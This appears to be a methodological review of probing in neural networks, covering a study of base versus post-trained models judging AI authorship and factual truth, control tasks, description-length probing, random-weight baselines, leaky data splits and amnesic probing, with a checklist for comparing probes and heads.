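In *Inside-Out*, the output was mostly a weaker version of the probe, while *Represented but misread* found outputs that were often worse than chance. *Represented but misread* covers six model families with 4 to 12 billion weights, and in each it compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version turned into an assistant by further training, called post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues.

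The models had to say whether a German text was the work of a human or an AI. There were 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. For each text, the study computed

$$s = \log P(\text{"AI"}) - \log P(\text{"human"})$$

from the probabilities of the two German answer words, and averaged it over both orders of the options.

A judge of this kind can go wrong in two ways, which psychologists separate with signal detection theory. The criterion is the point at which the judge switches from one answer to the other. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate the two classes, wherever that point lies. The study calculated it as

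$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where AUC is the AUROC of the scores, with AI texts as the positive examples. A $d'$ of 0 is chance and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Adding the same amount to every score can turn all the answers into "human", but it leaves the order of the texts, and therefore $d'$, unchanged. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores, and a badly placed criterion cannot cause that.

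In a pilot test with commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Their answers looked about equally poor, but Opus's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4-mini's had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34. Moving the threshold would have improved Opus's answers, but GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate human-written messages as more likely to be AI than AI-written ones.

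The next table gives $d'$ for the six open models. The linear probes read the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers, and the study tested them on held-out texts.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
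| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

With the same prompt for both versions, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and $d'$ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Over three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but $d'$ fell with all three wordings in only eight comparisons. The average decline is therefore reasonably well established, but a decline for any particular model and type of text is much less so.

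In most conditions the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so these figures mostly describe a leaning that rarely changed the printed answer. The study also found a likely reason for the wrong order in the chats. Most post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI messages, written to sound like a private group chat, were less formal than the students' messages.

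### Does the probe simply learn the question?

One could object that the comparison was unfair. The probe for the chats was trained on about 270 labelled messages from the same collection, so it could learn what separated these AI messages from these human ones. The model was asked a single question and had to rely on what it had already learned about AI writing. On this view, the labels defined the question for the probe, and the models' poor answers do not show that they failed to use something they had recognised.

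The study's simplest baseline supports the objection. A classifier trained on the same labels, using only counts of words and word pairs, reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe, and was nearly perfect on the other two collections. The probe's success therefore shows that the hidden states preserve ordinary features of wording, but not that the models can recognise AI writing in general. There may be no general feature to recognise, because a probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chats in the wrong order, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5 in both the Gemma and Qwen models.

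If the models lacked only labels, labelled examples in the prompt should help. Two examples made hardly any difference, but 16 raised $d'$ reliably in eight of 11 tests on the chats and four of six on the summaries. The models still scored far below the probes. On the chats, for instance, Gemma 3 4B reached a $d'$ of +0.48 as a base model and −0.27 after post-training. But 16 examples are far fewer than 270, so it remains unclear how much of the gap is due to missing labels.

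The study fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. In a control condition, the labels were random.

| Test texts | $d'$ of answers, correct labels | $d'$ of answers, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

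With enough labels, the output could use information that a probe could already read before this training. Probes at the text positions worked almost equally well before and after it. On the chats, where the signs of AI writing differ from those in news, the same training made the answers worse, although a new probe on the chats still had a $d'$ of 1.32. The answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model. Their correlation with the scores of a classifier based on word counts in the same news texts was 0.32, and it nearly vanished after the study controlled for the probe. This suggests that the fine-tuned model relied on features that the base model already represented.

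The objection therefore explains much of the gap between probe and answer, but less of the difference between base and post-trained models, which got identical prompts. In five cases in the study, both versions got 16 labelled examples, and the base model kept its lead in all five. A few examples did not undo post-training's effect on how the models handled the question.

### When post-training improves the answer

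The study repeated the comparison with a question whose meaning is much clearer. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, in 748 matched pairs of true and false statements. In every base model, a linear probe separated the two perfectly, which corresponds to the highest measurable $d'$, 4.54. The answers did not always do so:

| Model | $d'$ of answers, base | $d'$ of answers, post-trained |
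|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words, so their figures are less reliable.)

Two of the base models answered perfectly from the same prompt, so the question was clear enough for a model without post-training. Word counts should also be of little use here, because a classifier needs to know where each city is. One clue to what went wrong is that, in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on affirmative statements put the negated statements in the wrong order, as if it detected only whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the probe put them in the right order. The study did not test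 whether the models' answers matched the probe's output on individual statements.

Post-training data may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false and none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A partial search of Apertus's data gave similar results. This is only a correlation across two models, and searching for phrases can miss examples. The fine-tuning experiment shows that labels can set the direction of the answers, but the version without authorship labels did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning.

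### Locating the change

Base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same architecture, so one can combine them. Model stitching takes the first few layers from one version and the rest from the other. If fine-tuning had affected only the final readout, the version that supplied the upper layers would determine the result. On the textbook summaries, the opposite happened:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Early layers base, rest fine-tuned | Early layers fine-tuned, rest base |
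|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | +0.43 | −0.04 | +0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.50 (first 8) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16) | −0.48 (first 6) |

Both models have 32 layers, so weights in the first half of the network were enough to produce the difference. A weakness of the method is that stitching itself affects the scores, since some of Apertus's combinations scored above the better version and others below the worse one. The combinations stayed close to the originals on a factual judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed, but scores on that judgment were far from chance and so less easily disturbed.

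To find which part of the prompt is involved, which stitching does not show, the study used activation patching. This replaces some of one version's hidden states with the other version's while it processes the prompt. At layer 16 of Apertus, swapping the states at the text had almost no effect. The base model stayed at +0.43, and the fine-tuned one went from −0.04 to −0.11. Swapping the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, lowered the base model to −0.42 and raised the fine-tuned one to +0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

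By the middle of the network, the two versions of the model differed at the positions where the model processes the question. This supports the study's interpretation that post-training changed how the model reads a largely intact representation. Probes trained on one version and tested on the other also support it, since they lost little performance at the text positions but a good deal at the last position in the upper layers.

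Fine-tuning did, however, change the representation of the text to some extent. In Apertus, exchanging the text states in the lower layers carried over roughly a fifth to two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and direction. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly changed how the model represented negated statements. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states at the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement, although the base model did all the later processing. Its upper layers could therefore already read the improved representation. The same exchange in Apertus never produced more than 23%. Probing could not reveal the change in OLMo 2 because the base model's probe score was already perfect, so it could not rise when the representation became easier for the model itself to use.

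## What a successful probe can owe to the probe itself

Held-out accuracy above the baseline shows that a representation contains some information about a label. People who report such a score usually also want to claim that training put the information there or made it easy to read. But part of the score can come from the probe's own labelled examples, from the encoder's architecture, or from other properties that correlate with the label. A faulty split between training and test data can even produce a high score when the representation contains no information about the label.

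### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can predict labels unrelated to anything the encoder learned. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions and computes a vector for every word. Their probes predicted 45 part-of-speech tags from its first layer. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to all occurrences of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. ELMo's training cannot have arranged the vectors to suit these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

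| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These accuracies come from held-out sentences, but the same words recur there, so a probe that has memorised the words' random tags can still predict them. The random tags count as decodable, since the vector identifies the word and the word determines the tag. The control therefore shows that a probe with 1,000 hidden units could reach about 93% even if the encoder had done nothing for the labels except keep the words distinguishable.

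The larger probe became more selective with fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights, but not with dropout, the usual way to control a probe's complexity.

Selectivity also depends on the representation. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on other features. Selectivity is therefore an awkward measure of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which queries a language model through a trained prompt, reached 74.48% on random tags and so appeared unselective, although its other tests had suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or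 a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

A control works best when it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The study therefore also fits control probes to the real labels after shuffling them among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a LLaMA model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their performance. One can also randomise the representations instead of the labels, which *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic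 probes* (2020) found to be an equivalent control.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

A probe that memorises a tag for every word needs many examples, while one that finds a simple rule needs few. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They repeat this until Bob has everything. The total length is

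$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe fitted to all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it reads the representation $h_j$.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and the probe ends with the same loss, 0.2 bits per label, on two representations. On the first, the loss is already down to 0.3 bits after 100 labels, so the message takes $100 + 120 + 100 = 320$ bits. On the second, the loss is still 0.9 bits after 100 labels, so the message takes $100 + 360 + 100 = 560$ bits. The first message is shorter because the first representation made the rule easier to learn.

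Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without predicting them would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
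| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed 75% more bits to encode the random tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

They also tried a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Minimising the total message length removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

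### Should a probe be simple?

Hewitt and Liang found linear probes the most selective, which is an argument for using them, but simple probes can miss information. A probe with a hidden layer predicted which word each word depends on grammatically with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that the representation may encode some of this information nonlinearly. Pimentel and colleagues would use the most accurate probe regardless of its complexity.

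Kunz and Kuhlmann also object to restricted probes because there is no theory of how weak a probe must be for its success to be evidence about the encoder. Restricting a probe can reverse the ranking of two representations. With at most 512 or 1,024 training examples, depending on the task, their probes did better on BERT's context-free word vectors than on its sixth layer, but with more examples they did better on the sixth layer. In another test, they joined each of ELMo's context-free vectors to a copy of itself. The copy adds no information, but the doubled vectors beat ELMo's first layer with up to 2,048 examples. With more examples, the first layer won by 85.7% to 72.9%. Joining a vector to its copy doubles its squared length, so each gradient step changes the scores more, which probably explains the early advantage. Duplication could also shorten a code whose length falls when a probe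 learns faster, so description length is susceptible to such effects too.

When the aim is to compare a probe with a head, this dispute matters less, because the probe then needs the head's architecture.

### What an untrained encoder can already do

A network's architecture can make a label decodable before any training. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, studied this with recordings from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that register the tracks of charged particles as points in space, each with an electric charge. They compared a ResNet with 21 million weights to a PointNet-style network with 84,000, which processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each output across all points. They trained each encoder on a simple two-class task, froze it and fitted linear probes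 for other tasks. They also fitted probes to untrained encoders with random weights.

| Probe's task | Most common class | PointNet, random | PointNet, trained | ResNet, random | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of magnesium-20 decay | 54.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| Few, three or many tracks, oxygen beam | 48.2% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 60.1% | 70.1% |
| Three or four tracks, boron beam | 51.7% | 87.2% | 89.9% | 52.1% | 62.7% |

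A PointNet with random weights recognises nearly all of the decays, so the trained PointNet's 100% doesn't show that training taught it to recognise them. The researchers labelled these events by the particle's range and energy. Even with random weights, the largest values along a track probably reflect how far the track reaches and how much charge the particle leaves.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that the architecture contributed more than training in all 16 comparisons with linear probes. Their measure, the F1 score averaged over classes, makes the results look slightly more uniform than they are. Always predicting the more common of two classes scores about 0.34, while coin flips would score about 0.5, so an encoder at chance appears to contribute something. Measured by accuracy, the architecture contributed more in 14 of the 16. Both exceptions are the ResNet on boron events, where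 the random encoder was at chance and training added 10.6 or 12.2 points, depending on the training data.

An untrained encoder can match a trained one's probe score even when training has changed what the network can do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. Its linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network can generate useful molecules, so the study reasonably concludes that these probes were insensitive to what training had achieved.

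In other cases, pre-trained networks still score clearly higher than random ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) compares the two to separate information that is decodable from information that emerged in pre-training. The probes located the words in a sentence that answer questions such as who did something and where. Across four model sizes, the F1 score was 24 to 26% with random transformer layers and 36 to 45% with pre-trained ones. The word embeddings were also trained in both conditions, so the absolute scores do not come from a strictly frozen network. But because both conditions had the same trainable weights, the gap of 12 to 19 points is good evidence that pre-training contributed.

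The measured difference between trained and random weights also depends on the measure. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's layers above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using random weights as the null hypothesis of a statistical test, and reports that this eliminates some false discoveries in probing and makes many effects much smaller.

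A network with random weights is a suitable baseline for measuring the effect of training as a whole. A claim about one task or class needs a baseline network that had all the other training, such as a continual learner that skipped that task or a classifier retrained without that class.

### Answers from the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a small probe could often identify a word's neighbors from that word's BERT vector alone. This weakens a common argument for probing one vector at a time, which is that the probe then cannot work out the sentence's grammar from the other words. The probe named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. On BERT's lowest layer, all of these figures were between 6% and 12%.

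A probe could therefore learn grammar from its training labels, using the neighbouring words as clues. Kunz and Kuhlmann call the extreme version of this the context-only hypothesis, which says that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbours. They argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Random tags test only for memorisation, and vectors without context carry no information about the neighbours. An untrained encoder does mix in that information, but a trained encoder may give better probe results only because it preserves the information better.

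A more direct check is to fit a classifier to the suspected clue itself. *Represented but misread* did this for AI-written chat messages, using a classifier based on word counts, and it beat the median probe. If the probe does better instead, the result is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have supplied information about grammar or only summarized the same words more conveniently.

### Test examples that are not new

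The number of held-out examples means little if they are near-copies of training examples. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two such mistakes in its first version. The data consisted of pairs of replies, one of which people had preferred. One probe read the difference $\Delta$ between the two replies' vectors, and every pair appeared twice, as $+\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ with opposite labels. The split assigned each row separately, so one copy of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe was designed to reverse its answer when the sign of its input was reversed, so if it had memorised $+\Delta$, it automatically got $-\Delta$ right. This probe scored 84.5%.

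The other probe classified one reply at a time, and 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training set from the same conversation but with the opposite label. The probe identified the conversation, gave the test reply its partner's label and scored 21.75%, far below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, in which accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a split by row and 56% with a split by pair. A leaky split can therefore hide information that is in the representation, as well as make absent information seem present. The rule that accuracy far below chance is a sign of information assumes independent test examples, so it is unreliable when the split leaks.

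Duplicates can be less obvious than this. A control in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) should have been uninformative but still reached an AUROC close to 1, because identical or nearly identical activation vectors were on both sides of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns of the same problem with overlapping windows cut from one person's brain recording.

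The remedy is to keep everything from one source on the same side of the train-test split. This doesn't always change the result much. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem together and found that the AUROC of its probes for errors in a model's reasoning moved by at most 0.003 in five models. Grouping by source cannot show that a probe works outside its data set, where Barrett and colleagues' probes for gender mostly failed.

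### Settings that create a gap

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* re-examines a claim by Dani and Liebe about networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings. They had trained the last block of a pretrained encoder further on unlabelled recordings, and reported that a linear probe's AUROC then rose by 29.5 points for one model, CBraMod, and by 36.2 for another, BIOT. The reanalysis varied the layer that the probe read and whether dropout was on. These are its scores for CBraMod, with AUROC multiplied by 100:

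| Probe reads | Dropout | Pretrained encoder | After further training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Off | 92.00 | 92.02 | +0.01 |
| Encoder output | On | 87.12 | 87.53 | +0.40 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.29 | 85.35 | +2.06 |
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.36 | 74.04 | +8.67 |

Turning dropout on lowers the score by 4.88 points, and reading the reconstruction layer lowers it by 8.71. Doing both lowers it by 26.64, almost twice the sum of the separate drops. Dropout made the outputs vary more than twice as much as real differences between recordings did, and the ratio was slightly higher at the reconstruction layer. Further training seems to help by 8.67 points when both settings are wrong, but there is nothing left to gain when both are right.

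The rest of the reported improvement probably had a different cause. Unless the user set an undocumented option, the released code started the further training from random weights, while the comparison probe used the pretrained encoder. For BIOT, this difference was enough to produce a large gain, because on the two test patients a probe scored 90.1 on random weights and 55.0 on pretrained ones. The advantage of random weights disappeared when the reanalysis averaged over five other splits of the patients. Comparing against a baseline encoder can therefore also mislead if the test covers only a couple of people.

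Probe training caused a third problem. On a second collection of recordings, with every probe trained for ten epochs, further encoder training seemed to improve BIOT's score by 9.2 points. Using random noise instead of brain recordings for that further training still gave a gain of 7.6 points. When the reanalysis searched 30 probe settings for each encoder, with up to 500 epochs, the original encoder's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from further encoder training shrank to 1.7 points. The ten-epoch scores had mostly reflected how quickly a classifier learns from each set of features.

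Small errors in preparing the input can also affect a probe's result. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.534, no better than chance, when each text began with a duplicated start marker. The result changed once the duplicate was removed.

### Classifiers with little or no fitting

One way to avoid the trouble with learning rates and epochs is to use a classifier that needs neither. The nearest-mean rule from the unlearning experiments, for example, picks the class with the closest average representation. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) compared this rule with a linear probe on the same frozen image features. The rule scored 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% on CIFAR-100, and the probe scored 80.1% and 47.6%. When the scores are this close, an elaborate fit cannot account for much of the probe's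 success.

The rule still learns from labels, and it does not protect against leaky splits or useful random features. It also fails on layouts like the XOR example, where both classes have the same mean.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, fit nothing to the label. Their passive probe outputs a single number, $a^\top h(x)$, where $a$ is a random direction drawn once and fixed throughout training. Because $a$ is fixed, any change in how this number relates to a property must come from the encoder. In a stricter version, they remove the part of $a$ that the final head can read, which leaves only information that has no effect on the network's output.

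They used 256 such directions to track how difficult each example would be for the finished network and compared them with linear probes that they refitted at each stage. The table gives the squared correlation with difficulty, averaged over five networks per task.

| Task | Passive, start of training | Passive, end | Fitted, start | Fitted, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
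| Filling in missing parts of images | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.201 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.189 |

For classification, a fitted probe recovered much more at the end than at the start, while the passive probes recovered no more than before. The fitted probe's gain could still reflect a real change in the representation. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of what the best linear direction does, where $d$ is the number of features. With $d = 192$ and a best value of 0.189, that is 0.001. Passive probes can show that a property has spread through much of the representation, but they will usually miss one that occupies a few directions, so they are a poor substitute for a refitted head.

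### A checklist for comparing a head with a probe

1. Store the encoder's output once, in evaluation mode, and give the head and the probe the same vectors from the same layer.

2. Score both on the same held-out examples and labels. If the head learned from other data, such as distorted images or a different mix of classes, fit one probe to that data and another to the new data, so that the effect of the data is separate from the effect of refitting.

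3. Give the probe the head's architecture. Start one of the fits from the head's own weights and keep the best result, so that the probe cannot end with a higher training loss than the head.

4. Tune the probe equally hard for every encoder, choosing the settings on validation data, and try standardised features as well as raw ones. For a linear probe, check that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero at the end.

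5. Assign whole authors, patients, conversations or source images to training, validation or test before cutting them into examples. Then count the groups that appear on more than one side. The count must be zero.

6. Run the identical procedure on a baseline encoder. An untrained one tests the effect of training as a whole, and one that skipped the task or class tests the effect of that part.

7. Fit the probe to control labels that keep the suspected shortcut, such as word identity or position, and destroy everything else.

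8. Train the encoder from several random seeds and rotate the held-out groups. Five probes on one encoder are not five independent results.

9. Report the scores of the head, the probe and the baseline along with the differences between them. A gain of nine points means little if both scores are close to chance because neither probe had finished training.

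## Which measurement supports which claim

Researchers can measure a score carefully and still use it to support a claim they did not test. For example, a researcher who probes a network for the age of a text's author and gets a high score may write that "the model encodes age". That sentence can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

### Five meanings of "encodes"

| Claim | What supports it | What would refute it |
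|---|---|---|
| Age is statistically present in the representation | Any head or probe beats the baseline on held-out data | An argument from how the data arose, such as labels assigned by coin toss; a failed classifier is not enough |
| A simple reader can get it | A probe from a stated family beats the baseline | For linear readers, equal class means; otherwise, a well-fitted probe at the baseline on a large sample is good but not final evidence |
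| The model's own head reads it | The head beats the baseline without refitting | The head is at chance on a large sample, in AUROC as well as accuracy |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | Removing or altering the information changes behaviour more than control edits do | Behaviour stays the same after a complete removal, in a test that could have detected a change |
| Training put it there, or removed it | The same probe scores higher, or lower, than on a suitable baseline encoder | The two scores are the same |

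The second claim concerns usable information, so it is incomplete until one names the family of classifiers.

Some of these claims imply others. If the head can read age from the representation, then the information is present and a classifier from the head's family can read it too. If behaviour depends on what the representation contains about age, the information must be there, though perhaps in a form that no linear probe can read. The reverse implications do not hold. In Billa's copying task, a linear probe could read digits that the model's output layer did not yet produce. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims about features into six levels, from statistical presence to a full account of the mechanism, and also warn against treating the levels as a chain of implications.

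Papers often blur these distinctions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, using a language model as the main annotator. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Allowing for conventional phrases lowered this to 47.0%. Their scheme always counted "encodes" as a strong claim, though many authors use it to mean only "is decodable from". The figure therefore measures how ambiguous the wording is, not how many findings are wrong, as Joshi and colleagues stress.

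### When to trust the head and when the probe

A training-time head at chance does not establish that training removed some information, because a new probe may still recover it. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, for example, was at chance on race when a new probe was not. A new probe's failure shows only that probes of its family can't recover the information. After a LEACE edit, a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. Either a head or a probe can refute a claim of complete removal by beating the baseline.

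A probe's failure is stronger evidence if the probe has passed a positive control, meaning that it can detect something known to be there. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used small symbolic worlds to test whether a language model represents paths it did not choose. In an exploratory version of the test, a probe could name the unchosen path by identifying the chosen one and ruling it out. After Sion fixed this flaw, the probe passed its positive controls but scored only 52.1% on the test itself, where chance was 50%. Sion concludes that this result limits what the tested probe could find, not that the model lacks such representations.

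A second position is to trust the head when the claim is about what the system does. This works if the system acts on that head's output, as it does with a main classifier or a language model's output layer. An adversary head plays no part in the system's decisions after training, so the position fails there. The main classifier has its own weights and may still use age even if the adversary is at chance on it. The main classifier's accuracy measures how often the system is right, but doesn't identify the features it uses. The Waterbirds network scored 98% on average while relying heavily on backgrounds.

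A third position is that neither score can show that a model uses the information it represents, and that showing this requires an intervention. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about probes, on the premise that a network can carry information it does not need.

### Decodable, though the task does not need it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this premise with networks that classify sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

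They then froze the encoders and fitted probes with one hidden layer to tell past from present tense in other sentences. No word that revealed the tense appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so memorising such words could not help. They repeated the procedure to test whether probes could tell if the subject was singular or plural, and did the same for the object. These are the probes' accuracies for an encoder that averages the states of an LSTM run in both directions. Guessing gives 50%.

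| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varies | Pretrained: property constant | Word vectors learned from scratch: property varies | From scratch: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task left it almost exactly as decodable as before. Much of the decoding score came from the pretrained word vectors, but the properties were still decodable without them.

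The control was imperfect. Some present-tense pairs were probably included, because the automatic rules for selecting past-tense pairs agreed with the probing data's own labels on only 89% of sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. With smaller representations, the network did the task about equally well but the *c* was harder to decode, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information their task does not require.

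Neither experiment tested whether the networks' answers depended on the useless property. A network's answers can depend on a property that does not help it, and testing for this requires changing the representation.

### Removing what the probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test that removes a property and then measures the model's behaviour. They applied it to BERT's word predictions:

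1. Fit a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech, to the model's representations.

2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. If $W$ holds the probe's weights, a projection $P$ with $WPh = 0$ for every representation $h$ deletes everything that this probe can read.

3. Fit a new linear probe to what is left and remove its directions too. Continue until a new probe is no more than one point above always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

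4. Pass the edited representations to the model's own output layer, without refitting it, and measure how many words it now predicts correctly.

5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions. The property matters only if removing it does more damage than this.

6. As a second control, add the correct labels back to the edited representations and retrain the output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

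The table shows results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so the model predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before the edit.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 738 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 585 |
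| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 264 |
| Kind of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 133 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 36 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 22 |

The probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, 26 points above the baseline, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. For named entities, the probe was only seven points above its baseline, but removing the information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and importance. This is weak evidence, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The phrase-start result is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode and make no difference to the output.

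That conclusion holds for one layer and one way of using the model. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. In this setting, the middle layers mattered most for phrase boundaries. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

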